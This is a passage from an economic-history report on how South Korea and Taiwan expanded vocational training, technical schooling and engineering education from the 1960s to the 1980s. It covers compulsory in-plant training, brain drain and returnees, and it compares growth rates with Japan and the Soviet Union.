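The number of companies with in-plant training rose from 16 in 1967 to 81 in 1971, and the number of trainees from 3,890 to 14,303. Then the money for subsidies ran out, and the number of trainees fell to 10,799 in 1972. Meanwhile the government had begun to promote steel, shipbuilding, machinery and petrochemicals, which required more skilled workers than textiles or plywood. The government decided that companies would not train enough skilled workers voluntarily.

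In 1974 a temporary law required companies with 500 or more workers in six groups of industries, including mining, manufacturing and construction, to train new workers. A permanent law in 1976 lowered the threshold to 300 workers and let the government set an annual training quota for each industry, up to 10% of a company's workforce. Companies that missed their quota had to pay a levy. These rules came into use in 1977, which is probably why UNIDO's *Korean Industrialization Experience* (1983), written by an official of the Korean science ministry, dates compulsory training from that year.

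The table shows Ra's figures for selected years. "Authorized" training took place at private organizations, such as welfare bodies, whose courses the government had approved.

| Year | Public training | In-plant training | Authorized training | All trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,502 | 3,890 | – | 5,392 |
| 1971 | 11,268 | 14,303 | 7,415 | 32,986 |
| 1974 | 16,356 | 12,940 | 12,015 | 41,310 |
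| 1975 | 17,480 | 42,667 | 15,107 | 75,254 |
| 1976 | 18,164 | 96,820 | 10,669 | 125,653 |
| 1977 | 14,878 | 58,739 | 9,410 | 83,027 |
| 1979 | 28,488 | 90,992 | 9,817 | 129,297 |
| 1981 | 26,274 | 48,406 | 3,685 | 78,365 |
| 1987 | 22,593 | 14,208 | 9,258 | 46,059 |

In-plant training grew more than sevenfold from 1974 to 1976, then fell by 39% in 1977, just as the law extended to smaller companies. The likely reasons are that companies could now pay the levy instead and that they were hiring fewer people. Mining and manufacturing added 473,000 workers in 1976 but only 158,000 in 1977. However, hiring slowed further in 1979, and in-plant training almost returned to its peak that year. The quotas may also have changed, since the first ones took no account of a company's industry or size and companies protested strongly.

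### Short courses and long-term jobs

The number of trainees rose from 5,392 in 1967 to 125,653 in 1976, or 41.9% a year. This is a poor measure of how fast Korea's skilled workforce grew, because the figures are annual flows and the system had only just started in 1967. From 1968 to the peak in 1979, the growth rate was about half that, at 21.5% a year. By 1987 the number of trainees had fallen by almost two thirds.

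The courses were also short. At first, in-plant training lasted three to six months. Some courses later lasted as long as three years, but in 1987 courses of six months or less still made up 61% of the total. Ra describes most in-plant training as preparation for semi-skilled work. Even the shortened Soviet factory-school courses of 1933 lasted six months.

Employment in mining and manufacturing rose from 1.47 million in 1972 to 3.21 million in 1979, or 11.8% a year. All forms of vocational training had about 595,000 trainees from 1973 to 1979, while these industries added 1.74 million workers. Even if every trainee had taken and kept a job in them, about two thirds of the additional workers would have come from elsewhere. Some had attended technical high schools, but many must have learned entirely on the job.

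The number of trainees nearly doubled from 95,503 in 1991 to 180,018 in 1992 and reached 253,558 in 1997. Most of this increase came from short courses for existing employees, not from training new craftsmen.

### Foremen, instructors and foreign loans

Foremen did much of the teaching in the factories. Ra writes that an instructor there needed to know the work and have experience of it. A company could therefore start a course without first training teachers, which helps explain how in-plant training could grow so quickly. But using foremen took them away from production and did nothing to ensure that they could teach.

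Public training centres wanted instructors who knew both theory and practice. The Central Vocational Training Institute, near Seoul, took high-school graduates and trained them for two years as instructors in one of six trades, such as casting. Trainees spent 50 to 60% of the course on practical work and 5 to 15% on how to teach. The UN Development Programme and the International Labour Organization supported the institute. UN Photo's *National Vocational Training Institute in Korea* lists expert services, fellowships and special equipment among the aid.

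From 1972 the institute produced 180 instructors a year. If all of them had taught and none had left, Korea would have had 1,440 by the end of 1979. With 20 trainees each on one-year courses, they could have taught 28,800 people a year, about as many as public training had in 1979. In reality some left, and the public system also used other instructors, especially in its prison workshops. Still, the calculation suggests that one modest institute could supply a large part of the staff for public training. Another 91,000 people were training in factories, and the institute could not have supplied enough instructors for them too.

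Compulsory in-plant training could respond to a boom within two years, but training centres took longer to build and equip, and those the government planned during the boom opened after it had ended. Germany, Japan and Belgium each helped establish a centre, and Korea borrowed when grants became harder to get. The Asian Development Bank lent $3.7 million for five centres, and two World Bank projects, worth $37.8 million together, paid for 15 more. The first World Bank project ran from 1975 to 1980 and the second from 1977 to 1984, by which time the number of in-plant trainees had fallen by more than three quarters from its 1979 level.

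The government ran two shifts a day so that each building could train more people. It expected slightly fewer than 10,000 places in its 24 main centres to produce about 16,000 graduates a year. In 1981 these public institutes trained 13,013 people, reasonably close to the plan.

### Technical high schools and the skill test

Enrollment at technical high schools grew 172% between 1966 and 1975, to 124,000 pupils. That is 11.8% a year, about as fast as mining and manufacturing employment grew in the 1970s. Enrollment growth halved in the last two years of the period, apparently because graduates had trouble finding jobs. Some could not find suitable work after three years of technical schooling, even as the government was forcing companies to train craftsmen.

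Employers had doubts about the technical high schools. In a survey by the Korean Educational Development Institute, a large majority preferred to fill lower-skilled jobs with middle-school graduates who had a year of experience or vocational training, or even with academic high-school graduates who had a year of on-the-job training. They favoured technical high-school graduates only for jobs that needed more skill. Graduates of both the technical high schools and the training centres complained of unsuitable workshop equipment and said they had gained too little practical knowledge.

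Teachers were part of the problem. Colleges produced almost 1,100 graduates a year in vocational education, but until shortly before the World Bank's report most took better-paid jobs in industry. Those who taught often had little experience of factory work, because their course included only three months of it. By 1977 World Bank loans had re-equipped 30 to 40% of the technical schools' facilities, but many workshops were still crowded or out of date.

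National skill tests gave Korea a direct measure of quality that Japan and the Soviet Union lacked for most of their trainees. The government introduced the tests after the 1967 law and later made them compulsory for graduates of public training centres and vocational high schools. *Human Resources Planning in the Republic of Korea* (Kye-Woo Lee, 1983) reports that almost all trainees at public centres passed the basic craftsman's test in 1978, compared with 70% of vocational high-school graduates.

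The centres got better results without giving more hours of practice. Ra gives the example of a three-year high-school course for machine operators that spent 34% of its time on practical work, compared with 80% for a one-year course at a training centre. If both had school years of similar length, the high-school pupils had about a year of practice and the trainees less than ten months. Lee attributes the schools' lower pass rate to their poorer workshops. The centres may also have taught more narrowly to the test.

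In-plant trainees did not have to take the test, and Lee cites an estimate that only about 10% would have passed. If the estimate is correct, about 9,000 of the 90,992 in-plant trainees in 1979 met the standard. Public training had only 28,488 trainees that year, but if nearly all of them passed, it produced about three times as many qualified craftsmen as the factories did.

The same pass rates make the earlier boom look much smaller. From 1974 to 1976, the combined number of in-plant and public trainees nearly quadrupled, but the number who would have met the standard rose by only about 58%, from 17,700 to 27,800. This calculation depends heavily on the 10% pass rate, which is an estimate for people who never sat the test, and assumes the rate stayed the same throughout the 1970s.

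Workers who failed a test could still be useful. Research at the Educational Development Institute suggested that most of the demand was for people who could do many simple tasks with great dexterity, and a few months beside a foreman might be good preparation for that. But such trainees should not count as skilled manual workers when comparing South Korea with other countries.

### Engineers from the colleges

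The World Bank reports that Korean higher education, including two-year colleges, had 26,929 engineering students in 1965, 49,784 in 1970 and 73,743 in 1975. Their number grew by 10.6% a year over the decade. Four-year colleges and universities had about 209,000 students in 1975, of whom 21.2%, or some 44,000, studied engineering. In 1982, according to UNIDO, these institutions had 173,530 engineering students. The number had grown by an average of 21.5% a year over those seven years, twice the earlier rate.

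The colleges did not have enough professors for this expansion. In 1982 they had one for every 56 engineering students, compared with one for every 23 students in the natural sciences. Across all subjects, the number of students per teacher rose from about 21 in 1975 to 33 in 1982. The government acknowledged that quality had improved only modestly and planned to send more teaching staff abroad. The crowding probably left less time for laboratory work and individual supervision, but UNIDO gives no test results or failure rates that would show how much the graduates' education suffered.

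Two-year vocational colleges, the main source of technicians, grew even faster, from 42,500 students in 1975 to 211,404 in 1982. About half of the students were in engineering and natural science. Some of the increase may have come from renaming other colleges, which officials were discussing in the mid-1970s. Lee complained that the two-year colleges imitated the four-year ones instead of preparing students for a distinct job, and that companies did not know how to use their graduates.

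### Researchers from abroad

Korea recruited some of its most specialized people from among its citizens overseas. In 1966 the government founded the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) to help industry choose, adapt and improve foreign technology. Companies could run imported plants, but few could modify them, so KIST did research for companies on commission.

Researchers who came home received subsidized housing, modern laboratories and salaries that Park puts at ten times the national income per head. KIST chose 18 scientists in its first round, and by the end of the 1970s the government had recruited 410 people. The programme started from nothing, so a percentage growth rate would mean little. Each recruit arrived with a foreign education, and often experience, that Korea did not have to wait for or pay for at the time.

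Even so, 410 people over more than a decade was not many. The World Bank estimates that about 15,000 Koreans moved to the United States between 1962 and 1966, and that fewer than a sixth of them were professionals. If the share was one in seven, more than 2,000 professionals, including doctors as well as engineers, left for the United States in those five years. The Bank considered the outflow moderate compared with that from India or the Philippines.

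Foreign aid involved far more people than the recruitment programme. UNIDO reports that from 1951 to 1980, technical assistance to Korea trained 17,424 people and brought in 3,913 foreign experts. These totals cover many fields besides industry. They also suggest a different approach from Meiji Japan's, since more than four Koreans were trained for every foreign expert who came.

To train researchers at home, the government opened a graduate school in 1973, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science (KAIS), which gave students full financial support. KAIS and KIST merged in the 1981 reorganization of government research institutes to form the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). KAIST awarded 61 doctorates and 368 master's degrees that year.

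According to Park, KAIST awarded 40 to 50% of all Korean master's degrees and doctorates in science and technology. If that share applied in 1981, KAIST's output that year would imply a national total of only about 900 to 1,100 degrees. Yet Korea already had about 22,000 scientists with such degrees, so either many of them had studied abroad or Park's figure is too high for that period.

Companies at first made little use of researchers. Korea had three centralized corporate research laboratories in 1967 and 14 in 1976, but 52 in 1980 and 138 in 1984. KIST and similar institutes employed researchers before companies wanted them, much as the Meiji government had done with its engineers.

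### What the official counts can support

UNIDO cites official estimates that South Korea had 203,000 engineers and technicians from two-year and four-year colleges, 22,000 scientists with higher degrees, and 510,000 skilled workers around 1980. The number of engineers and technicians is about ten times the 19,500 implied by Park's ratio and the 1961 survey. If the two estimates refer to 1961 and 1981, the number grew by 12.4% a year, or 13.0% if the later figure includes the scientists.

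| Measure | Period | Growth factor | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational trainees per year | 1967–1976 | 23.3 | 41.9% | 2.0 |
| Vocational trainees per year | 1968–1979 | 8.6 | 21.5% | 3.6 |
| Technical high-school pupils | 1966–1975 | 2.7 | 11.8% | 6.2 |
| Engineering students, all higher education | 1965–1975 | 2.7 | 10.6% | 6.9 |
| Engineering students, four-year colleges | 1975–1982 | 3.9 | 21.5% | 3.6 |
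| Mining and manufacturing employment | 1972–1979 | 2.2 | 11.8% | 6.2 |
| Engineers and technicians at work (reconstructed) | 1961–1981 | 10.4 | 12.4% | 5.9 |

The last row is the closest available measure of growth in Korea's stock of engineers and technicians, but it is uncertain. Park does not specify which year the ratio describes, and the early figure may have been based on people's jobs rather than their diplomas. If the later estimate describes 1979 instead of 1981, growth rises to 13.9% a year. A range of 12 to 15% is reasonable for engineers and technicians together. The number of engineers alone may have grown at a different rate, because the official estimate does not separate the two groups.

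Technicians may well have made up most of the increase. Zaslow, in *Scientists and Engineers in South Korea*, found that the typical member of this group in 1990 was a man in his late twenties or early thirties who had graduated from a junior college and worked in manufacturing. By most other countries' standards, he would be a technician. His age also indicates that the workforce had expanded recently and that many of its members had little experience.

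The count of skilled workers is much less reliable. The official figures show growth from 279,670 in 1961 to 510,000 two decades later, only 3.1% a year, yet the training system alone had 904,000 trainees between 1967 and 1981. Some of them certainly left industry or took more than one course, but the later estimate must also use a narrower definition of "skilled". Planners in the mid-1970s evidently used a much broader one, because they thought Korea would need another 1.0 to 1.5 million skilled workers in five years.

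Their plan for 1977 to 1981 assigned the Office of Labor 70% of this requirement, or 700,000 to 1,050,000 people. The vocational training system had about 496,000 trainees in those years, roughly half to 70% of what the planners had asked for, even if every semi-skilled trainee is counted as a success.

### Shortages, wages and the levy

Employers still complained of shortages. Wages in the footwear industry rose in the 1970s because firms could not find enough skilled workers, and from the middle of the decade many construction workers left for better-paid jobs in the Middle East. According to Ra's sources, this was a planning failure, because officials had forecast how many people to train without allowing for the number who would go abroad.

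In 1979 wages rose by 28.3% while labour productivity rose by 15.5%, which increased the labour cost of each unit of output by about 11%. Lee mainly blamed the shortage of college graduates, whose rising salaries pulled up the pay of technical and skilled workers. He thought employers hired too many college graduates because they valued academic credentials over ability, and because high-school graduates wrote poorly and knew little of foreign languages. Inflation must also explain part of the gap, because the wage figure appears to be in current prices. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Korea trained too few craftsmen.

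In *Korean Industrialization, Skill Demand, and Wage Premium*, Changkeun Lee found that the share of industrial wages paid to non-production staff kept rising from 1955 to 1980. This suggests that industry could absorb more educated people, although non-production staff include clerks and managers as well as engineers.

The levy was the weakest part of the compulsory system. In 1979 it averaged 131,892 won per worker whom a company failed to train, while training one cost 538,380 won. A company could therefore save three quarters of the cost by paying. Of the 1,215 companies under the obligation, 484 did so. Kye-Woo Lee gives the breakdown by size:

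| Workers in the company | Companies obliged to train | Companies that trained | Share that trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–499 | 430 | 198 | 46% |
| 500–999 | 372 | 207 | 56% |
| 1,000 or more | 413 | 326 | 79% |

Besides the cost, most small companies had too few trainees to organize sensible classes. The 1979 quota was 6.7% of the workforce, so a company with 300 workers had to train about 20 people, perhaps in several trades. Large companies could organize such classes. Although 40% of companies paid the levy, those that trained accounted for 76% of the required places.

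Even a car maker whose training centre Lee considered a model for other companies had itself trained only 451 of the 1,801 production workers it hired in 1978 and 1979. It took 657 from other companies, benefiting from their training, 341 from vocational high schools and 125 from outside training centres. Its workforce grew by 345 in 1979 although it hired 911 people, so roughly 570 must have left, some probably for jobs with other employers.

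Critics also blamed the government's rules, which set standards for the curriculum, equipment, instructors and length of every course. A company that missed any one standard could not get its programme approved. By 1986, two thirds of the companies under the obligation were paying the levy. Lee had recommended replacing compulsion with tax deductions worth twice the cost of training, partly because companies offered existing employees nothing to improve their skills.

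Defenders reply that Korea had already tried voluntary training. Apprenticeship had failed, and subsidies had led only 81 companies to train workers by 1971. In 1973, with neither subsidies nor compulsion, companies trained 14,124 people while mining and manufacturing added 311,000 workers. Despite his earlier criticism, Lee told Ra in a 2011 interview that the government had needed compulsion to supply enough skilled workers. Korea's system also compared well with those of Brazil and Colombia, where companies normally paid a levy to a public agency and in-plant training remained uncommon.

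The defenders are probably right about the 1970s. Compulsion led hundreds of companies to start training workers, even though paying the levy was cheaper. But the boom also helped, since companies that were short of workers had good reasons to train. After the slump of 1980 the same obligation achieved much less, and by 1987 in-plant training had fallen by 84% from its 1979 level. Ra concludes that the government introduced compulsion at the right time but kept it for too long. The government began to replace the system in 1995, when it moved training funds into a new employment insurance scheme that reimbursed companies for their courses.

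## Technical schooling and returning engineers in Taiwan

Taiwan relied mainly on schools to train workers, whereas South Korea forced companies to do it. Taiwan's Nationalist government, which had moved from mainland China in 1949, used a series of four-year economic plans to decide how many young people should learn a trade. Technical schools and colleges grew quickly. But many of the best university graduates left for the United States, and until the late 1980s few came back. So for much of this period, Taiwan had educated many more engineers than were working there.

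### Steering pupils into vocational schools

Taiwan's third four-year plan, in 1961, was the first to treat schools as suppliers of labour. According to *臺灣30年教育改革下技職教育的轉向* ("The Transformation of Technological and Vocational Education Under Taiwan's 30 Years of Educational Reform") (Lin, 2023), factories would train semi-skilled workers, vocational high schools would train skilled workers, and junior colleges would train technicians. The plan called for new classes of 50 students each, with 96 for skilled workers (4,800 places) and 66 for technicians (3,300 places).

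A year later, researchers from Stanford University reported that Taiwan had only 0.4 technicians per engineer, compared with 1 to 2.5 in advanced economies. The government responded with manpower plans that set a ratio of academic to vocational pupils, which it could influence through the number of places in each kind of school. Pupils took an entrance examination after junior high school. The best could enter public academic high schools, while the others went to vocational schools or left education, according to Taiwan Review's *Recrafting The Vocations* (1989).

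| School year | Target (academic : vocational) | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | – | 63:37 |
| 1967 | 60:40 (1966 plan, no fixed date) | about 60:40 |
| 1972 | 50:50 (1968 plan) | – |
| 1976 | – | 49:51 |
| 1977 | 40:60 (1968 plan) | – |
| 1987 | 30:70 (1976 plan, no fixed date) | 32:68 |

The targets come from Lin, and most of the actual figures come from *Taiwan Review*. The 1967 ratio comes from *高職教育的發展* ("The Development of Vocational High School Education"), a page on a Taiwanese education portal.

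From 1968 the targets also counted five-year junior colleges, which took pupils straight from junior high school, as vocational, but the actual figures leave these colleges out. They had about 102,000 pupils of high-school age in 1987, based on the difference between Taiwan Review's total for junior colleges and Guo's narrower count in *Graduate Education Reforms and International Mobility of Scientists and Engineers in Taiwan*. Adding these pupils changes the 1987 ratio to 27:73, so the government slightly overshot its last target. It probably missed the 1977 target, because Taiwan would have needed about 87,000 such pupils to reach 40:60 in 1976, nearly as many as it had a decade later, when junior colleges were much larger.

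### Whether planning led or followed demand

Planners can hardly take credit for Taiwan's early industrial growth, because their first target, 60:40, was roughly the existing ratio, which had barely changed since 1950. Industrial production in 1970 was ten times that of 1952, according to Taiwan Review's *More and better jobs* (1970). Factories had found their workers elsewhere, many of them on farms. Surveys showed that from 1961 to 1966 the number of ordinary workers rose by 56.5% and the number of skilled workers by only 6.9%, so the ratio of skilled to ordinary workers fell by about a third. This looks like the skill dilution in Soviet factories, though it happened over a longer period and with no sign of a similar collapse in quality.

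In 1970, officials estimated that industry needed about 52,000 new technicians and production workers a year, but the schools could supply only 14,000. The government planned to add at least 180 industrial classes within three years, partly funded by World Bank loans. At 50 pupils a class, these would have added 9,000 places, enough for about 3,000 graduates a year from a three-year course.

Forecasts also kept changing. Chiu (1981), an education researcher, reviewed six sets of long-term targets and seven projections of supply and demand from only 15 years. He wanted targets set by field of study instead of type of school, and retraining for people the plans had prepared for the wrong jobs. *Training and Skills Development in East Asia* (1997), an article on Taiwan and three other economies, found no good evidence of how much training policies had contributed.

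Planners did, however, change what pupils studied. Taiwan's Ministry of Education counts 197,151 academic high-school pupils in 1972 and 206,019 in 1987, an increase of less than 5%. The number of vocational pupils more than doubled between 1976 and 1987. The education portal attributes part of this shift to parents, who came to think better of vocational schools as industry developed and the government invested in them. But when the government stopped favouring vocational schools in the 1990s, pupils moved back to academic ones. Academic pupils outnumbered vocational pupils by 2002 and made up 56% of the total in 2005. The economy had also changed by then, but such a quick reversal suggests that many earlier pupils would have chosen an academic school if there had been room.

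By 1986 the planners themselves thought they had expanded technical schooling too much. They forecast a surplus of 60,000 people with vocational high-school education and 24,200 with junior-college education, alongside a small shortage of university graduates, and recommended a modest increase in academic places. On the whole, they were much more successful at filling vocational schools than at predicting industry's needs.

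### The junior colleges

After the Stanford report, education minister Yen Chen-hsing approved many five-year colleges. Other junior colleges offered two-year courses for vocational-school graduates or three-year courses for people who had finished either kind of high school. Guo's figures below leave out the first three years of the five-year course, when pupils were of high-school age.

| Academic year | Junior colleges | Junior-college students | Four-year undergraduates |
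|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–51 | 3 | 1,286 | 5,374 |
| 1960–61 | 12 | 7,888 | 26,737 |
| 1970–71 | 70 | 55,301 | 92,850 |
| 1980–81 | 77 | 105,246 | 153,088 |
| 1987–88 | 68 | 153,947 | 192,933 |

The number of students at the colleges rose sevenfold in the 1960s, or 21.5% a year. But they taught many subjects besides engineering, including accounting, journalism and home economics.

Private owners ran most of the colleges, which let the government expand technical education without paying for all of it. *The Changing Face of Technological and Vocational Education* calls this mostly private system the main mechanism behind Taiwan's move from labour-intensive to high-technology industry. Huang Wu-hsiung, a mathematician who led the education reform movement of the 1990s, called the private colleges expensive and poor in quality. Other reformers complained that these colleges could become degree-granting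 institutes without getting better teachers or equipment.

Lin considers that last charge unfair to the officials who had tried to enforce standards. At first they allowed only six conversions a year and rejected even the leading public college because its site was too small. A later minister relaxed these rules in 1997. So the argument was partly about what the colleges became after Taiwan had industrialized, and it is less relevant to their teaching in the 1970s.

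In 1989 Kirby Yung, the official in charge of vocational education, wanted to abolish the three-year colleges because the skills they taught no longer matched industry's needs. He thought the two-year and five-year colleges could do better. According to Guo, teachers at Taiwan's public four-year institutions were usually better qualified than those at private ones, even though private tuition cost three times as much. The same was probably true of junior colleges, since the private ones also depended mainly on fees.

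Employers nevertheless seem to have wanted the graduates. In 1995 the head of Ming Chi, a private technical college, said that each graduate had 10 to 20 job openings to choose from. He had an interest in praising his school, but he said this while complaining that more than 90% of his graduates continued their studies instead of taking a job. In 1993 junior-college graduates filled 8,981 of the 10,172 transfer places at universities. Transferring kept them out of industry for at least a couple of years, though some would have returned to it as engineers.

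### Students, graduates and people at work

The growth rates differ widely by level and period.

| Measure | Period | Growth factor | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior vocational pupils, all fields | 1950–1976 | 17.7 | 11.7% | 6.3 |
| Senior vocational pupils, all fields | 1976–1987 | 2.2 | 7.6% | 9.4 |
| Vocational pupils in industrial schools | 1950–1986 | 24.3 | 9.3% | 7.8 |
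| Junior-college students, all fields | 1960–1970 | 7.0 | 21.5% | 3.6 |
| Junior-college students, all fields | 1970–1987 | 2.8 | 6.2% | 11.5 |
| Four-year undergraduates, all fields | 1960–1987 | 7.2 | 7.6% | 9.5 |
| Master's degrees in engineering, yearly average | 1975–80 to 1986–90 | 5.2 | 17.0% | 4.4 |
| Professional and technical workers | 1966–1969 | 1.05 | 1.6% | 44 |
| Craftsmen and production labourers | 1966–1969 | 1.6 | 17.3% | 4.3 |

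The third row is the most comparable to Korea's technical high schools, where enrolment grew by 11.8% a year from 1966 to 1975. Enrolment in Taiwan's industrial schools grew from about 8,900 pupils to 216,000. The earlier figure includes junior vocational schools, which taught younger children, and leaving them out would make growth look faster. Taiwan phased these schools out after it made nine years of schooling compulsory in 1968.

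Taiwan's junior colleges resemble Korea's two-year colleges, whose enrolment rose by 25.8% a year from 1975 to 1982. That rate, like Taiwan's, describes a brief expansion and covers all subjects. Science and engineering students made up only 27% of Taiwan's college enrolment around 1970. That was about 25,000 people counting only four-year undergraduates, or 40,000 including junior college students.

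The number of graduate engineering degrees grew fast from a very low base. Taiwanese universities awarded about 350 master's degrees in engineering a year in 1975–80 and 1,850 a year in 1986–90. Engineering doctorates rose from fewer than seven a year to 113 between the same periods, or by 31% a year. Science & Engineering Indicators' *S&E doctoral degrees in selected Asian countries/economies, by field* (2004) gives annual figures, including 8 in 1975 and 98 in 1988.

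Only the last two rows of the table describe people at work, and neither is a good count of skilled industrial labour. "Professional and technical" also covers occupations such as teaching and medicine, while "craftsmen and production labourers" includes anyone on an assembly line. Three years is also too short a period to judge by. Still, the figures suggest that factories were adding production workers much faster than they were adding people who could design or supervise the work. The school figures cannot replace a count like Uchida's for Japan, because they do not show how many graduates took technical jobs in Taiwan.

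The factories recruited many women, but few women became engineers. From 1961 to 1966, the number of female workers rose by 58.2% and that of male workers by 19.9%. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, men made up 87% of Taiwan's scientists and engineers in 1990, compared with 66% of its labour force.

### The graduates who left

From 1950 to 1980, Taiwan's Ministry of Education allowed 63,061 college graduates to study abroad, and 7,240 (11.5%) returned. More than 90% of students abroad went to the United States. Migration Information Source's *Brain Drain and Gain* estimates that about a fifth of all college graduates left for further study in the 1970s and 1980s. If engineers left and returned at these rates, about 200 of every 1,000 engineering graduates went abroad and 23 came back, leaving Taiwan with about 823.

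The real loss of engineers was almost certainly larger. *Coming back home after the sun rises* (Kenney, Breznitz and Murphree, 2012) describes Taiwan in the 1960s as one of the countries that lost the most talent, especially in engineering and science. As late as 1970, 65% of those who returned had advanced degrees in the humanities and social sciences. If that share held over the three decades to 1980, at most about 2,500 people with degrees in other fields came back.

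When the same fraction of each graduating class emigrates, a country has fewer engineers, but their number grows at nearly the same rate. Growth changes when that fraction changes, so Taiwan's stock of engineers grew more slowly than its schools' output while emigration was increasing, and it could grow faster once fewer people left or earlier emigrants returned.

One reason so many left was that Taiwan offered them little advanced training and few jobs. It had no doctoral programmes before 1967, and in 1975 its universities awarded 32 doctorates while American universities awarded 550 to Taiwanese students. Stan Shih, who founded the computer maker Acer, recalled that graduates first had good opportunities at home when foreign electronics companies arrived.

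### The graduates who returned

In the 1970s, only a few hundred people with advanced degrees returned to Taiwan from the United States each year, such as 367 in 1972 and 276 in 1973. The number rose to 1,977 in 1988, 4,674 in 1992 and 5,700 in 1994. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported 5,200 returnees with master's degrees or doctorates in 1992, more than 80% of them from the United States, which is consistent with Guo's figure for that year.

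Migration Information Source reports that 50,000 migrants returned between 1985 and 1990. This figure must include many people without advanced degrees, because even six years at the 1992 rate would have brought back only about 28,000 people who had them. Counting all 50,000 as engineers would greatly overstate how many engineers Taiwan gained.

Still, returnees could help Taiwan add highly trained people faster than its own universities could alone. From 1991 to 1995, the universities awarded about 6,600 master's degrees and doctorates a year in science, engineering and social science. The 4,674 people who returned in 1992 equaled 71% of that output, although some had studied other subjects. Many also had work experience that new graduates lacked. *Taiwanese 'Brains' Leave U.S*, a 1989 report in the Los Angeles Times, described three engineers who were going home with a combined 56 years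 at companies such as IBM and Intel.

The increase took only a few years because the returnees had already been trained, at other people's expense. Nearly 56,000 of the students who left between 1950 and 1980 had not returned, leaving Taiwan a large reserve to recruit from. A country can draw on such a reserve only once, and not all of these people wanted to move. The number of returnees fell to 2,185 in 1996, when the American economy was improving, jobs in Taiwan were harder to find and a military crisis with China had made the island less attractive.

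Taiwan's government encouraged returns by helping with airfares and job placement and keeping a register of people abroad. It also employed 2,783 overseas scientists and engineers between 1971 and 1980, often as visiting professors or lecturers. South Korea did better at bringing people home. Song's *Reversal of Korean Brain Drain* reports that more than three quarters of Koreans who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the 1980s returned within three years. From 1981 to 1987, only about 20% of Taiwan's students abroad came back, though that figure covers all students, not just those with doctorates.

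### ITRI, RCA and the Hsinchu Science Park

In 1973 the government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) to import foreign technology, master it and pass it on to local companies. ITRI's electronics laboratory, ERSO, learned semiconductor manufacturing from the American electronics company RCA, where some ERSO engineers trained in the 1970s. Overseas Taiwanese who worked at RCA had helped set up the laboratory. Unlike most students abroad, ITRI's trainees had jobs waiting in Taiwan that required exactly what they had learned. The programme also avoided a long wait for Taiwan's universities to train engineers, since they awarded only 40 engineering doctorates from 1975 to 1980.

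ITRI then moved whole research groups into new companies. One of these, United Microelectronics, opened in 1980 under Robert Tsao, who had neither studied nor worked in the United States. Another, the chipmaker TSMC, followed in 1987. Its founding chairman was Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive whom the government had recruited from America to run ITRI.

Sources disagree about how much returning engineers contributed to the industry's rise. Migration Information Source credits them with fuelling the high-technology boom and notes that former migrants made up 20% of executives at large Taiwanese companies by 1987. Kenney and colleagues argue that most came home only after local entrepreneurs, foreign companies and the state had already built the industry. Philips, for example, sent engineers and managers to train Taiwanese staff after it opened a picture-tube factory in 1970.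 Six of the 11 early computer and chip companies that Kenney and colleagues examined had no founder who had studied or worked in the United States. The sample is small and contains only companies that survived, but the timing supports their view, since the large increase in returns came after 1988.

Taiwan was also not ready for some early returnees. In the mid-1980s ITRI worked with three memory-chip companies that Taiwanese engineers had founded in Silicon Valley. The companies struggled, apparently because Taiwan could not yet absorb such advanced production, and one collapsed after five years.

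The government opened the Hsinchu Science Park in 1980, with subsidized Western-style housing to attract Taiwanese from overseas. In 1994 the park's companies employed 34,564 people, including about 360 with doctorates and 3,500 with master's degrees. By 2000 they employed 102,000, of whom 4,108 (4%) were returnees. US-educated Taiwanese had founded 113 of the park's 289 companies, so a small number of returnees created jobs for many more people, most of whom had never worked abroad.

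## The fastest growth rates compared

Taiwan has school figures for how many people studied engineering, but no good count of how many then worked as engineers in Taiwan. Japan, the Soviet Union and South Korea have such counts, or enough figures to reconstruct them. Comparing all four countries therefore takes two tables, one for workers and one for students and trainees.

### People at work

| Country and category | Years | Start | End | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Known loss of quality |
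|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, engineers | 1880–1890 | 86 | 482 | 18.8% | 4.0 | None visible |
| Japan, engineers | 1900–1920 | 1,565 | 14,162 | 11.6% | 6.3 | Small; graduates of newer schools patented less |
| Soviet Union, engineers in industry, with or without diplomas | 1928–1932 | 18,000 | 74,000 | 39.5% | 2.1 | Severe; many had no engineering education |
| Soviet Union, engineers with diplomas | 1928–1941 | 30,000–50,000 | about 290,000 | 16–21% | 3.7–4.7 | Narrow specialties; low entry standards until the mid-1930s |
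| South Korea, engineers and technicians | 1961–1981 | 19,500 | 203,000 | 12.4% | 5.9 | Crowded colleges; effect on graduates unknown |
| Taiwan, professional and technical workers | 1966–1969 | – | 1.05 times the start | 1.6% | 44 | Unknown; includes teachers and doctors |
| Soviet Union, skilled industrial workers | About ten years to 1937 | – | 1.7 times the start | 5.5% | 13 | Severe in the early 1930s |
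| South Korea, skilled workers | 1961–1981 | 279,670 | 510,000 | 3.1% | 23 | Most in-plant trainees would have failed the basic test |
| Taiwan, skilled workers | 1961–1966 | – | 1.07 times the start | 1.3% | 52 | No sign of a collapse |

Uchida counted the Japanese engineers directly. The Soviet stock of diploma holders and the Korean stock of 1961 are reconstructions, so their growth rates could easily be off by a couple of percentage points. The rates for skilled workers are even less reliable, because each country seems to have changed its definition of "skilled" between the two dates.

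### Students and trainees

| Country and category | Years | Start | End | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, engineering graduates per year | Mid-1890s to mid-1910s | about 25 | almost 200 | about 11% | 6.7 |
| Russian republic, higher-education students, all fields | 1927/28–1932/33 | 114,200 | 331,800 | 23.8% | 3.2 |
| Soviet Union, specialized secondary students, all fields | 1927/28–1940/41 | 189,000 | 975,000 | 13.5% | 5.5 |
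| South Korea, vocational trainees per year | 1967–1976 | 5,392 | 125,653 | 41.9% | 2.0 |
| South Korea, engineering students, all higher education | 1965–1975 | 26,929 | 73,743 | 10.6% | 6.9 |
| South Korea, engineering students, four-year colleges | 1975–1982 | about 44,000 | 173,530 | 21.5% | 3.6 |
| Taiwan, junior-college students, all fields | 1960–1970 | 7,888 | 55,301 | 21.5% | 3.6 |
| Taiwan, pupils in industrial vocational schools | 1950–1986 | about 8,900 | 216,000 | 9.3% | 7.8 |

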